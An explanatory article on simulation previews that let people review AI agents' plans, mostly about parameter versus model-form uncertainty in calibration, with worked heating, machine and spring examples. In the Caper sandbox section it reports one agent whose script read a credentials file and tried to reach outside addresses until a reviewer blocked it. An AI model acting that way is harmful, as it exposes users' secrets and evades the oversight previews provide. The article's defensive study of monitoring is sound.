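# Model-form uncertainty and unrepresented variables in simulation previews of AI plans

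## What a simulation preview shows a reviewer

A simulation preview is a simulator's prediction of what a proposed plan would do, which a reviewer examines before anyone carries the plan out. The practice predates AI agents. Engineers run computer models to choose between product designs, and system administrators list the changes a script would make before running it. AI agents are programs that use a language model to choose and take actions such as editing files, booking travel or adjusting equipment. They make previews more important because they can produce plans faster than a person can think through the consequences, some of which are permanent.

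The planner is the system that proposes the plan, the simulator is the model that predicts its result, and the reviewer is the person or program that approves or refuses it. One piece of software can fill two of these roles, as when a language model forecasts the outcome of its own plan. A preview can be wrong because someone gave the simulator a wrong number, because the simulator's equations misdescribe the world, or because the plan changes something the simulator does not track.

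### One plan, from proposal to approval

In this example, a meeting room holds 20 people. It is 21 °C inside and 1 °C outside, a difference of 20 kelvin (K; one kelvin is the same size as one degree Celsius). A fan brings in 200 litres of outdoor air per second (L/s), or 10 L/s per person. The building's owner has told an AI agent to cut the room's heating energy, and the agent can change the thermostat setting and the fan speed.

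Most of the heat goes into warming the incoming air. A cubic metre of air weighs about 1.2 kg, and warming 1 kg of it by 1 K takes about 1,000 joules, so the heat needed is

0.2 m³/s × 1.2 kg/m³ × 1,000 J/(kg·K) × 20 K = 4,800 W, or 4.8 kW.

Heating each litre per second of outdoor air therefore takes 24 W. The room also loses heat through its walls and windows. Suppose, in round numbers, that this loss is 100 W for every kelvin of temperature difference, or 2 kW in all, and that the 20 people and their laptops give off 2 kW. The gain offsets the loss, so the heater has to supply only the 4.8 kW that warms the outdoor air.

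The agent, as planner, proposes to lower the thermostat from 21 °C to 19 °C. The simulator calculates that the difference from outdoors would shrink to 18 K, so the room would lose 340 W/K × 18 K, or 6.12 kW, to the incoming air and through the walls. The occupants supply 2 kW of this, which leaves 4.12 kW for the heater. Over a ten-hour day, the heating energy would fall from 48 kWh to about 41 kWh. The building manager, as reviewer, sees on a screen that the room will be at 19 °C and that the heating will use about 14% less energy. The manager may approve the plan, refuse it, or send it back and ask for 20 °C. The agent changes the thermostat only if the manager approves.

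The preview is useful here because the manager could have guessed the temperature from the plan but not the saving. Seeing both, the manager can decide whether the saving is worth the temperature.

Someone also had to accept the simulator, which is a separate decision. *APEX* (2026), a scheme for scheduling factory production with the help of AI agents, proposes that experts first approve the model by testing the software and reviewing its effects on representative scenarios. An authorised person would then check each candidate schedule against the approved model and release one specific version of the schedule. A manager who looks at the preview of the meeting room usually takes the earlier approval of the model for granted.

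### Inside the simulator

The simulator of the meeting room needs a single equation:

C · dT/dt = P + G − (H + ρcq)(T − T_out)

The left side is the rate at which the room stores heat. C is the heat needed to warm the room and its contents by 1 K, and dT/dt is how fast the indoor temperature T is rising. On the right, P is the heating power, G is the heat from people and laptops, H is the heat loss through walls and windows per kelvin, q is the flow of outdoor air, ρ and c are the density and specific heat of air, and T_out is the outdoor temperature. The room warms when more heat enters than leaves. Once the temperature has settled, the left side is zero, and solving for P gives the sums above.

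A simulator's state is the set of variables it tracks, which here is only the indoor temperature. A parameter is a fixed number in the equations, such as C, H or G, that engineers must often estimate from data. The thermostat setting and the airflow are inputs because the plan can change them. The simulator computes its outputs from the state, parameters and inputs, and here it predicts only the indoor temperature and the heating power. The quantities of interest are the outputs that the decision depends on. For the manager, these are the day's heating energy and the room temperature.

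These terms follow, with small simplifications, the US National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024). The committee that wrote it adds that the line between state and parameter can blur, because the state of one model may be a parameter in another. In the room, G is fixed at 2 kW. A more elaborate simulator could track people as they come and go, and the number present would then be part of its state. Whoever builds the simulator decides which quantities are state and which are parameters, usually long before a particular plan comes up for review.

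The standard vocabulary for assessing a simulator comes from the National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012). Verification means checking that the program solves its equations accurately. For the room, an engineer could compare the program's answer with the hand calculation. Calibration means inferring the unknown parameters from measurements. An engineer could log the room's temperature while the heater runs at constant power, then choose the values of C and H that best reproduce the log. Validation means comparing the model's predictions with the real system to find out how accurate the model is for its intended use.

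The council's committee illustrates calibration and validation with a bowling ball. The task is to predict how long the ball takes to fall 100 m when the only available tower is 60 m high. The model has one unknown parameter, the acceleration due to gravity, which the experimenters pretend to know only to be between 8 and 12 m/s². They calibrate the model by timing drops from 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 m, which narrows that range. They then validate it by predicting the time for a 60 m drop and making the drop, and the two times agree. The committee concedes that it is still hard to quantify how much confidence to have in the 100 m prediction.

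A simulator is validated only for particular quantities of interest. In the committee's example, the same model of a machine part may give a much more certain estimate of the average stress than of the maximum stress. So the building manager who hears that the simulator "has passed validation" learns little without also knowing which outputs the engineers compared with measurements and how closely they had to match.

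### Digital twins, dry runs and forecasts

The meeting room's simulator is a small example of a physics-based model. Engineers call such a model a digital twin when they tie it to one particular physical system, update it with data from that system and use it to make decisions about that system. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of heating and cooling control, describes a digital twin of a university classroom in Odense, Denmark. The twin combined weather forecasts and predictions of occupancy with a grey-box model, meaning physical equations with coefficients that engineers fit to measurements. An optimiser used the model to search for good control settings. The system kept the classroom about as comfortable as commercial controllers do, while leaving room for energy savings.

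The Odense twin controlled the classroom, but a twin can also help a human reviewer. Air traffic controllers traditionally note each flight's key details, and their plan for it, on strips. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) describes how a digital twin of UK airspace can display an AI agent's plans as such strips, so that people can assess them in a familiar format.

In software, the simulator can be much closer to the real system. Engineers use Terraform to set up servers and networks from a written configuration. HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* describes a dry run that reads the current state of the remote systems, compares it with the configuration, and lists the changes needed to make them match, without making any of them. The apply command also shows such a list and, by default, asks for approval before it acts, but HashiCorp warns that the final effect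 can differ if someone alters the system in the meantime.

A sandbox, an isolated environment where software can run without affecting anything outside it, goes further than a dry run because it actually executes the command. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a preview of this kind, called Caper, for agents that write code. Its motivating case is the command `make clean && make`, which normally deletes old build products and recompiles the program. A file in the project determines what "clean" deletes, so the same command might remove only the build products in one project but the source code and its whole history in another. A reviewer who reads only the command can't tell these cases apart.

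Caper takes a snapshot of the sandbox, runs the command there with the network switched off, and records what the command does. It then compiles a short report of file changes, attempted network connections, printed output, and any access to passwords or other protected data. The reviewer therefore sees what the command did inside the sandbox, not a prediction of what it would do. In one recorded case, an agent wanted to run a script whose name suggested that it checked the project's dependencies. The report showed that the script had read a credentials file and tried to connect to three outside addresses, and the reviewer blocked it. If the reviewer approves a command, the sandbox keeps the changes. If not, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

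The reviewer in this system is a language model. Wu and colleagues argue that frequent permission prompts wear people out, and they cite Anthropic's figure that users approve 93% of the prompts in its coding agent, Claude Code. They tested Caper on 102 dangerous tasks in which the harm was hidden inside a tool that an innocent-looking command invoked. Under Caper, 7.8% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with at least 35.3% under each of six existing systems, most of which judge a command's text without observing its effects. This is good evidence that a preview can add information that the plan does not contain, at least when the harm is deleted or overwritten files, which the sandbox records directly.

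Often there are neither reliable equations nor a copy of the system to run. A learned model may then supply the forecast. A world model is a model, often learned from data, that predicts what follows from an agent's action. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026), a survey, gives the classical form as

ŝₜ₊₁ = WM(sₜ, aₜ)

where sₜ is the state at time t, aₜ is the action, and the hat on ŝₜ₊₁ marks the next state as a prediction. The survey's example is an agent that is about to click "Purchase" on a website. It first has the model imagine the page that would come next, and revises its plan if that page contains an error or an unintended charge. Developers of recent agents often skip the training of a separate model and, as *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) observes, simply prompt the language model to simulate the outcome, a practice whose effect on safety Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive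 Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, found to be uneven.

### What advocates claim for previews

In *From Control to Foresight*, He and Lim (2026) make the most explicit case for showing previews to the people who supervise AI agents. They argue that users currently approve or correct an agent's actions one at a time and have to imagine the consequences unaided. They propose "simulation-in-the-loop", in which the agent shows the user several possible futures, each with its main risks and trade-offs, before the user commits to one.

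He and Lim's example is a trip through several cities. The agent prefers a cheap flight with a one-hour connection, and a user who saw only that option might well accept it. With the simulation, the user also sees a 30% risk of delay on the agent's choice, a later flight that avoids the risk for another $50, and a flight into a different airport that the user had not considered. He and Lim claim that users would gain foresight as well as control, and would discover constraints and preferences that nobody had stated at the start. The figures are illustrative, and the paper sets out a perspective without testing it on users. The user learns of the delay risk because the simulator in the example has an estimate of delays to show.

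He and Lim consider simulation feasible for games and for running code but much harder in open-ended settings, where a language model that predicts its own future may invent things, omit critical dependencies or be too optimistic. They add that looking further ahead gives more foresight but compounds the uncertainty.

The Digital Twin Consortium, a trade association with over 200 members, makes a stronger claim in a February 2026 manifesto by van Schalkwyk and Whiteley, published in *Framework for Trustworthy AI Agent Deployment*. The manifesto says that an agent may only propose actions, and that something else must validate each proposal against constraints before it takes effect. It presents digital twins as the natural place for this check. In its example for buildings, the agent queries the building's twin for comfort ranges and compliance with building codes before adjusting the heating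 or cooling. The manifesto asserts that such arrangements already work in hospitals, factories and power plants, but gives no measurements. Its lead author works for a company, XMPro, and the text advises agent developers to consider partnerships with digital twin vendors, so the claim of success is partly a sales argument. The check is also narrower than a full preview, because a twin can compare a proposed setting with a list of permitted ranges without predicting what the setting will do.

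Independent reviewers are more reserved, though they favour a similar arrangement. For heating and cooling, *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026) finds language models more credible when they propose actions subject to simulation, optimisation or human review than when they control a building without limits. The review also notes that the studies with promising simulation results do not test how the controllers behave under real disturbances, equipment faults or operator intervention. Its evidence from real buildings comes mainly from one research programme, which reported energy savings of 47.9% over about seven and a half weeks in an office. This energy result does not show whether a preview would have helped anyone make a better decision.

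## Parameter uncertainty and model-form uncertainty

The building manager judges the thermostat plan by two numbers, 19 °C and a 14% saving. Both depend on the simulator's equations and on the values an engineer put into them. Parameter uncertainty means not knowing the right parameter values, assuming the equations are correct. Model-form uncertainty, also called structural uncertainty, means not knowing whether the equations themselves are right. An engineer can find out how much parameter uncertainty matters by rerunning the simulator with other values, but every run uses the same equations.

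### Running the simulator over plausible values

Suppose the meeting room is in an older building, whose walls lose heat twice as fast as in the earlier example. The engineer estimates H, the heat loss per kelvin, at 200 W/K with a standard deviation of 40 W/K, so the true value probably lies between 160 and 240 W/K. With a difference of 20 K between indoors and outdoors, the walls lose 4.0 ± 0.8 kW. Heating the incoming air takes another 4.8 kW and the occupants supply 2 kW, so the heater needs to supply 6.8 ± 0.8 kW.

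This equation is simple enough that the engineer can work out the effect of H on paper. In a larger simulator, the engineer draws a value for each uncertain parameter from its distribution, runs the simulator, records the output and repeats. The spread of the outputs is the uncertainty in the prediction. If the heat from the occupants were also uncertain, say 2.0 ± 0.3 kW, the heater's power would be 6.8 ± 0.85 kW, because the squares of independent uncertainties add. Halving the uncertainty in H would reduce this to ± 0.5 kW, whereas knowing the occupants' heat exactly would only reduce it to ± 0.8 kW, so the engineer should measure the walls first.

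The same uncertainty can matter a great deal for one quantity of interest and hardly at all for another. If H is 160 W/K, lowering the thermostat by 2 K reduces the heater's power from 6.0 to 5.2 kW, a saving of 13.3%. If H is 240 W/K, the power falls from 7.6 to 6.64 kW, a saving of 12.6%. A manager therefore needs a better value of H to size a new heater, but not to decide on the thermostat plan.

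Ranftl, Rolf and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics*, review how engineers now do this for more demanding simulators. They ask, for example, how uncertain the stress in the wall of the aorta is when the parameters in the tissue equations are uncertain. A single run of a biomechanical model can take hours to weeks, and a reliable estimate of the output's uncertainty typically needs thousands to millions of runs. Engineers therefore run the full simulator a manageable number of times, fit a fast approximation to the results, called a surrogate or emulator, and draw the samples from that. They often have to calibrate the model first, for instance by stretching strips of the material and inferring its stiffness and how uncertain that stiffness is. An uncertainty range produced this way and shown with a preview covers only the parameters that someone chose to vary.

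More data of the right kind reduces parameter uncertainty. If one test of the room gives H to within 40 W/K, sixteen independent tests of the same quality give it to within 10 W/K, and the uncertainty in the wall loss drops from 0.8 to 0.2 kW.

### When no value is the right one

The room's equation contains a single indoor temperature, which amounts to assuming that the air is perfectly mixed. Suppose this is nearly true at an airflow of 200 L/s, where the engineer calibrated H. The agent now proposes to halve the airflow. The simulator predicts that the heater's power will drop from 6.8 to 4.4 kW, because there is half as much outdoor air to warm. But with the slower fan, warm air from the radiator stays near the outer wall, where it is 25 K warmer than outdoors, although the room's average is still only 20 K warmer. The wall then loses 5.0 kW instead of 4.0 kW, and the heater needs 5.4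 kW. The actual saving is therefore 21%, rather than the 35% shown to the manager.

Another thousand hours of measurements at 200 L/s might have narrowed the estimate of H to 200 ± 1 W/K, which is correct, but the preview of the slower fan would still have been 1 kW too low. The narrow range would have made the preview look more trustworthy.

Kaheman, Kaiser and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Discrepancy Models From Experimental Data*, put a wrong parameter and a wrong equation side by side. Their example is the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard mathematical model of a system that keeps swinging without an outside push:

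dx₁/dt = x₂

dx₂/dt = α(1 − x₁²)x₂ − x₁

Here x₁ is the position, x₂ is the velocity, and the true value of α is 0.5. In one test they gave the simulator the right equations but set α to 0.1. In the other they kept α at 0.5 but deleted the last term, −x₁, which pulls the system back towards the centre. The system starts at position 0.5 with zero velocity. Without the last term, both right-hand sides are zero there for every value of α, so the simulated system never moves, while the real one starts to swing. Changing α can therefore fix the first simulator but not the second.

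To tell the two uncertainties apart, an engineer can ask whether any parameter values would make the simulator match reality under all the conditions that matter. If so, the error is in the parameters; otherwise, it is in the equations. The engineer can apply this test exactly only where the truth is known, as in this example, because a wrong equation may fit a few measurements taken under similar conditions very well.

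### Kennedy and O'Hagan's equation

In 2001 the statisticians Kennedy and O'Hagan published a framework for calibration that gives each kind of error its own place. In its simplest form,

z = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

Here z is a measurement of the real system under conditions x, which for the room are the outdoor temperature, the thermostat setting and the fan speed. The simulator's output under x at its best parameter values, θ, is η(x, θ). The discrepancy, δ(x), is the difference between reality and that output. It depends on x because a simulator can be accurate under some conditions and wrong under others, as the room's simulator is at the two fan speeds. The measurement error, such as the noise in a heat meter, is ε. Parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about θ, and model-form uncertainty is uncertainty about δ.

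Kennedy and O'Hagan's original equation also multiplies η by a constant, ρ, which can correct a simulator that is wrong by the same proportion everywhere. Under the usual statistical assumptions, which mogp-emulator's *Discussion* of the equation lists, the simulator, the best parameter values, the discrepancy and the measurement error are independent before anyone looks at data.

Li and Xiong (2026), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, distinguish tuning parameters, which have no physical meaning and serve only to make the model work, from physical parameters, such as a wall's heat loss, which have a true value. The value of a physical parameter that best fits the measurements differs from the true value exactly when the equations are wrong.

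An engineer who has estimated δ can add it to the simulator's output as a correction. *Model Validation and Uncertainty Quantification, Volume 3* describes building a digital twin this way, using data to quantify the discrepancy and then adjusting the twin's output to reflect the measurements. The correction applies only to quantities that someone has measured, and only under conditions like those of the measurements.

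### Why data cannot separate the two

Suppose the engineer now logs the room with the slow fan and finds that the walls lose 5.0 kW at a difference of 20 K. This fits an H of 250 W/K with no simulator discrepancy, an H of 200 W/K with a discrepancy of 1.0 kW, or an H of 150 W/K with a discrepancy of 2.0 kW. More readings with the slow fan will only confirm the total. Yet the three explanations imply different heat losses for a plan that speeds up the fan, because the loss through the wall itself would remain and the loss from poor mixing would not.

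Statisticians say that the parameter and the discrepancy are confounded. O'Hagan (2016) gives the general argument in *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models*, a lecture on uncertainty quantification (UQ). If reality is ζ(x) and the simulator's output is η(x, θ), then for any value of θ, the discrepancy δ(x) = ζ(x) − η(x, θ) makes the simulator plus δ match reality perfectly. So even with unlimited measurements, which would reveal ζ exactly within their range, θ could in principle be anything.

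The prior, the probability that the statistician gives to each possible value before seeing the data, determines the split between θ and δ. A common choice for δ is a Gaussian process with mean zero, a probability distribution over smooth curves that makes positive and negative discrepancies equally likely and large ones less likely than small ones. With this prior, the shape of the discrepancy can be learned from the data, but *An Introduction to the Calibration of Computer Models* (2023) warns that such a flexible term can correct the simulator's predictions in many ways, which makes the parameter hard to pin down.

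### The simple machine

The standard demonstration comes from Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014). A machine turns effort, x, into work. Their simulator is a straight line,

η(x, β) = βx

where β is the machine's efficiency, with a true value of 0.65. The real machine loses some of the work to friction, and the loss grows with the effort:

ζ(x) = 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x)

At an effort of 1, the real machine does 0.62 units of work, close to the 0.65 given by the line with the true efficiency. At an effort of 4, the machine does 2.17 units and the line gives 2.60.

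In the lecture, O'Hagan reports what happens if an analyst ignores the discrepancy and fits the line to noisy measurements. Each entry below gives the estimated efficiency and the uncertainty calculated in that analysis.

| Range of effort | 11 measurements | 31 measurements | 91 measurements | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2 | 0.549 ± 0.063 | 0.656 ± 0.038 | 0.611 ± 0.021 | 0.605 |
| 0.1 to 4 | 0.562 ± 0.029 | 0.570 ± 0.017 | 0.571 ± 0.012 | 0.565 |
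| 2 to 6 | 0.533 ± 0.023 | 0.529 ± 0.011 | 0.528 ± 0.007 | 0.529 |

In the middle row, the true value of 0.65 lies three times the stated uncertainty away from the estimate after 11 measurements, and more than six times after 91. The estimate has hardly moved, but the analyst has become much surer of it. In the top row, the estimate after 31 measurements is almost exactly right, by luck, and 60 more measurements make it worse. The estimate also depends on where the analyst measured, because the line has a single slope, which is fitted to the measured part of the curve.

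A wrong parameter can also hide most of the error in the equations. At an effort of 4, the line with the true efficiency is too high by 0.43. The line with the fitted efficiency of 0.565 gives 2.26, which is only 0.09 too high. An engineer who checks the calibrated simulator against measurements sees the smaller error, and O'Hagan notes that it takes a lot of data to see any curvature in the real machine's behaviour.

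His second example is closer to what a reviewer might see in a preview. An object in a hot medium warms up and then cools as the medium cools. The quantity of interest is the object's highest temperature, and the true value is 12.17, reached at time 2.24. The simulator uses the wrong formula for the cooling. With 91 measurements taken before time 1, the calibrated simulator predicts a peak of 19.42 ± 1.55 at time 5.00. With 91 measurements spread from time 0.4 to time 4, on both sides of the peak, it predicts 11.85 ± 0.08. That is accurate enough for most purposes, but the error is four times the stated uncertainty.

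Adding a discrepancy term δ to the simple machine, with a zero-mean Gaussian process prior, makes the uncertainty in the efficiency much wider. The uncertainty no longer shrinks around a wrong value as the data grow, but the estimate still misses the true value of 0.65. Predictions within the range of the data, such as at an effort of 1.5, are good and improve with more measurements. The estimate stays wrong because the real discrepancy is negative everywhere and grows with effort, while the prior gives more weight to discrepancies that are small and of either sign, so the analysis attributes part of the friction to a lower efficiency.

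Predicting outside the data is harder. When all the measurements come from efforts up to 4, adding more of them does not improve the prediction at an effort of 6. O'Hagan reports that the prediction there is still acceptable but gets worse for larger efforts. Far from the data, the Gaussian process has no information about the discrepancy, so the prediction returns to the calibrated line. The prediction's uncertainty is wide there but may still be too narrow.

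Knowing the true efficiency would not be enough either. At an effort of 6, the real machine does 3.0 units of work. The straight line with the fitted slope of 0.565 predicts 3.39, which is 13% too high, and the line with the true slope predicts 3.9, which is 30% too high. Correcting the efficiency while keeping the straight line therefore makes the prediction worse. This matters for previews because a plan often takes the system somewhere it has not been before, which is often the reason for running a simulator.

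The simple machine is a toy example with a deliberate error, but Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan argue on theoretical grounds that the same findings are typical of science-based simulators in general. I find the argument about confounding persuasive because it needs no assumption about the machine, but it doesn't establish how large the errors will be in a given case, and they can be small. For example, *A Frequentist Approach to Computer Model Calibration* (2014) reports that the estimated discrepancy was negligible for practical purposes in a simulator of a fluidized bed, in which gas bubbles up through solid particles.

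### What outside knowledge can do

The data alone cannot separate the parameter from the discrepancy, so someone has to supply knowledge about how the simulator is wrong. For the simple machine, O'Hagan adds what an engineer would expect of friction, which is that the loss is zero at zero effort, starts gently, and then increases. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan recover the true efficiency only with realistic priors of this kind. To predict beyond the data, the engineer must also know how the discrepancy behaves there, which O'Hagan calls "seriously challenging".

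Other statisticians have looked for weaker assumptions that would do the same job. L₂ calibration, for example, defines the right parameter as the value that brings the simulator closest to reality on average over the range of conditions. This removes the ambiguity, but *Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) calculates that this value is 0.5658 for the simple machine, so even unlimited data would lead the analyst to the wrong efficiency. The same paper proposes splitting the discrepancy into a part that remains at the true parameter value and a part that comes from using a wrong value. To tell them apart, the analyst has to state the average of the first part over some range of conditions, and may assume it is zero if nothing better is available. The resulting estimates are uniformly better than those of L₂ calibration, but only slightly better under the default assumption. Solving the zero-average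 condition by hand for efforts between 0.2 and 4 gives an efficiency of about 0.574, because friction makes the true average discrepancy negative.

Li and Xiong extend this method to discrepancies that change with the parameter in a more complicated way. They apply it to mirrors for extreme ultraviolet lithography, a process for making computer chips, and report accurate predictions at temperatures far above those in their data. This is the best evidence here that a calibrated simulator can be extrapolated, but it comes from one application, reported by the method's inventors. The method also still needs a stated average for the discrepancy.

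Kaheman and colleagues instead assumed that the discrepancy in their oscillator was a combination of a few terms from a list of candidates, and their algorithm found the missing pull towards the centre from the measurements. Unlike a Gaussian process, this method also shows the engineer which term to add to the equations. It worked in a case where every state variable was measured and the missing term was on the list.

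*An Introduction to the Calibration of Computer Models* describes a less formal alternative, in which the engineer calibrates the simulator, studies where it fails, improves it, and calibrates again. In the room example, the rise in the fitted H from 200 to 250 W/K when the fan slowed down would give an engineer good reason to doubt the mixing assumption, because slowing the fan does not change the walls.

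### Cases where the distinction is hard to draw

An engineer could write two versions of the room's simulator, one with mixed air and one with a warm and a cool layer, and add a switch that selects between them. The switch is a parameter, and data can show which setting is more probable. This turns model-form uncertainty into parameter uncertainty for those two candidates, but it's still possible that neither version is right. Ranftl and colleagues include model selection, the search for the most probable model specification, in the same Bayesian framework as calibration, but the probabilities have to add up to one over the candidates someone has written down. A richer model can also add parameters that may be uncertain. The two-layer version needs a number for how fast air passes between the layers, and Ranftl and colleagues describe a persistent trade-off between errors from simplification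 and errors from uncertain parameters.

The simple machine shows the same thing more clearly. *Uncertainty quantification*, a set of lecture notes, writes the real machine as θx / (1 + x/a), with θ = 0.65 and a = 20. Someone who uses this formula as the simulator but does not know a has only parameter uncertainty, which measurements will narrow. Someone who uses the straight line θx has, in effect, fixed a at infinity without knowing it. The same gap in knowledge can therefore be parametric or structural, depending on the simulator.

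Treating a parameter as constant when it varies over time is a structural error, though it can look like parameter uncertainty. Suppose that H averages 200 W/K but varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 40 W/K, because wind removes heat from the outer wall. After 400 days of measurements, the engineer knows the average to within ± 2 W/K. A preview of tomorrow's heating that uses this range greatly understates the uncertainty, because tomorrow's H is still uncertain by ± 40 W/K. The engineer can make H depend on wind speed, or at least show the day-to-day spread in the preview. Variation in space raises the same problem, and Ranftl and colleagues handle it with random fields, which give a property such as stiffness a different uncertain value at each point of the material.

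Numerical error fits neither definition well. Suppose the agent turns the heater down so that the room will eventually settle 2 K lower, and the equation implies a drop of 1.26 K in the first hour. A program that advances in one-hour steps applies the initial rate of cooling to the whole hour and reports a drop of 2 K. With 15-minute steps it reports 1.37 K, and with one-minute steps 1.27 K. The parameters and the equation are right in every case, and the engineer can find and remove the error without measuring the room, which is the job of verification. O'Hagan groups such errors, along with bugs, with errors in the model's structure, which is reasonable for someone who only wants to know how far the output might be from the truth, but less helpful to someone who has to decide what to fix. Numerical and structural errors can also get mixed up in calibration, because, as *Calibration and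 Sensitivity* points out, the inputs that engineers calibrate may include artificial ones such as mesh size, the spacing of the grid on which a program solves its equations. An engineer who tunes the grid to match the data may end up with a numerical error that cancels a physical one only under the conditions in which the data were collected.

### Agreement among several models

Agreement between simulators is evidence against structural error only to the extent that their builders made different simplifications, and engineers who learned from the same textbooks, wanted a fast program and had the same sensors are likely to have left out the same things. Suppose ten firms each build a simulator of the room that assumes perfectly mixed air, and each simulator understates the heat loss with the slow fan by 1 kW, plus or minus 0.1 kW of its own error. The ten previews will agree to within a few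 tenths of a kilowatt, but their average will be wrong by almost exactly 1 kW, because averaging cancels the errors that differ between the simulators and leaves the error they share. Disagreement is still informative, since at most one of two conflicting previews can be right.

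## Model error in quantities nobody has measured

An engineer with a heat meter can find that the simulator's heating power is 1 kW too low with the slow fan, then add 1 kW to its predictions. But reviewers often have to judge quantities that nobody has measured. *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities* (Oliver, Terejanu and colleagues, 2014) points out that this is the normal case, because nobody would need to predict a quantity that had already been measured under the planned conditions.

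Suppose the meeting room of the first example has a thermometer but no heat meter. The engineer runs the heater at a constant 4.8 kW with 20 people present. The simulator predicts 21 °C but the thermometer reads 20 °C, a discrepancy of −1 K that the engineer can use to correct the predicted temperature for similar days. The agent now proposes to heat the empty room to 21 °C on a Saturday, with the fan at the same speed, and the manager wants to know how much power that will take. If the room was too cold because the walls lose more heat than the simulator assumes, the heater will need about 7.2 kW. If it was too cold because the people and laptops gave off less heat than assumed, the heater will need 6.8 kW, as the simulator predicts. The temperature correction is the same in both cases, so the manager can't use it to tell which power is right.

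### Why a correction to the output does not carry over

Oliver and colleagues start from the way engineers build most physical simulators. They take a theory that nobody doubts in the situation at hand, such as the conservation of energy, and fill its gaps with cruder formulas, called embedded models. In the room, the energy balance is the reliable theory. The rule that the walls lose H watts per kelvin is an embedded model. Leaving out the symbols for the experimental conditions, the whole simulator is

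R(u, τ) = 0, y = Y(u, τ), q = Q(u, τ)

where R is the reliable theory, u is the state, and τ is the quantity that the cruder formula supplies. The simulator computes both the measured output, y, and the quantity of interest, q, from u and τ.

Kennedy and O'Hagan's framework adds a discrepancy to y and estimates it from measurements of y. The quantity of interest, q, would need its own discrepancy, but there are no measurements of q from which to estimate it. An engineer could guess the discrepancy in q but could not test the guess. The engineer also can't work it out from the discrepancy in y, because knowing y is generally not enough to calculate q. Portone, White and Hart (2025) reach the same conclusion in *Quantifying model prediction sensitivity to model-form uncertainty*, and give the example of quantities deep inside a system, where no sensor fits.

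Correcting a simulator's output can also violate physical laws, an objection raised in *Embedded Model Error Representation for Bayesian Model Calibration* (2018). In the room example, if the engineer lowers the predicted temperature to 20 °C and changes nothing else, the simulator's formulas give a heat loss of 6.46 kW, while the heater and the occupants supply 6.8 kW. The remaining 340 W is unaccounted for.

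The remedy is to put the error term inside the doubtful formula by replacing τ with τ + ε wherever it appears. The same ε then affects both the measured output y and the quantity of interest q, so measurements of y help estimate ε and, through the equations, improve the prediction of q. If the wall formula is the doubtful part, the thermometer reading implies a wall loss of 118 W/K instead of 100 W/K, and the simulator then gives 7.2 kW for Saturday. If the engineer had put the error term in the occupants' heat, the same reading would have led to 6.8 kW, so the engineer has to specify where the error is.

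It also needs the doubtful formula to stay within the range where someone has tested it. This is less restrictive than it sounds, because the formula may depend on fewer things than the whole simulator does. In an example from Oliver and colleagues, a building may be under a load it has never carried, but the formula for how its material stretches depends only on local conditions such as strain and temperature, which may be well within the range engineers have tested in a laboratory.

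Later work follows the same principle. *Model Error Embedding with Orthogonal Gaussian Processes* (2026) describes an approach that puts error terms in the components where the builders know they made approximations. Portone and colleagues add that an engineer can write such a term, with a plausible range for it, before any data exist, and then calculate how much of the prediction's variance comes from it. But when *Bayesian Calibration for Prediction in a Multi-Output Transposition Context* (2024) compared methods for predicting three outputs from measurements of one, the embedded approach consistently overestimated one output and underestimated the other two. *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025), a review, still lists as future work a method that reliably widens the uncertainty when a prediction leaves the range of the data.

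### A mass on a spring

Oliver and colleagues test their approach on a mass attached to a spring and a damper, a device that resists motion as a car's shock absorber does. The simulator is

m·x″ + c·x′ + k·x = 0

where m is the mass, x its position, x′ its velocity and x″ its acceleration. Newton's second law is the reliable theory. The embedded models are the spring force, k·x, and the damping force, c·x′, with c constant.

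The real damper is different. Its motion warms the fluid inside, which makes the damping weaker:

c(T) = exp(T₀/T − 1)

dT/dt = c(T)·(x′)² − (T − T₀)/τ

Here T is the temperature of the fluid, T₀ is the temperature of the surroundings, set to 20, and τ is now a cooling time, set to 1. A cold damper has c = 1, and c falls to 0.82 at a temperature of 25. The spring's true stiffness, k, is 3. The "real" system is a computer program, so the researchers know the right answer, but they hide these equations from the imaginary modeller.

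The modeller pulls the mass to position 4, lets go, and records its position at times 1 to 8, with a measurement error of about 0.01. The modeller uses one such record, for a mass of 1, for calibration and another, for a mass of 2, for validation. The quantity of interest is the maximum velocity of a mass of 5, but the modeller has never measured a velocity or run the system with that mass.

Oliver and colleagues repeat this exercise three times, giving the modeller different background knowledge each time. At first the modeller trusts the equations and treats only k and c as unknown. Calibration gives narrow ranges, around 2.95 for k and 0.8 for c. The modeller then checks the fitted model against the data used to fit it by calculating the credibility of each measurement, which is roughly the probability, under the model, of outcomes at least as unlikely as the one observed. A value below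 0.05 or 0.01 counts against the model. For several measurements, including those at times 2, 6 and 8, the credibility is about 10⁻⁶ or less.

The model's errors are small. With k = 2.95 and c = 0.8, the equation predicts a position of −1.85 at time 2, and the measured position is −1.92. The 4% difference is seven times the measurement error, so noise can't explain it. Oliver and colleagues reject the model for the heavier mass, even though its errors may be small there too, because the analysis gives the modeller no indication of how large they will be.

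In the second version the modeller is sure of the spring and suspects the damping formula, but doesn't know what is wrong with it. The modeller lets c vary at random and learns the centre and width of its distribution from the data. The width describes how much c has to vary for a constant-damping equation to cover the measurements, so it would remain even with unlimited data. Such a model may fit well, but Oliver and colleagues refuse to extrapolate from it, because a modeller who doesn't know why c varies has no reason to expect it to vary at a mass of 5 as it does at a mass of 1.

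In the third version, the modeller also knows that the damper gets warm. The equations, the random c and the data are the same as in the second version, but this knowledge lets the modeller reason about heavier masses. When the damping is weak, the damper absorbs energy at an average rate proportional to 2ck/m, so a heavier mass should heat it more slowly and c should vary less. The spread of c at a mass of 1 should therefore be wider than necessary for a mass of 5, so using it there would be conservative.

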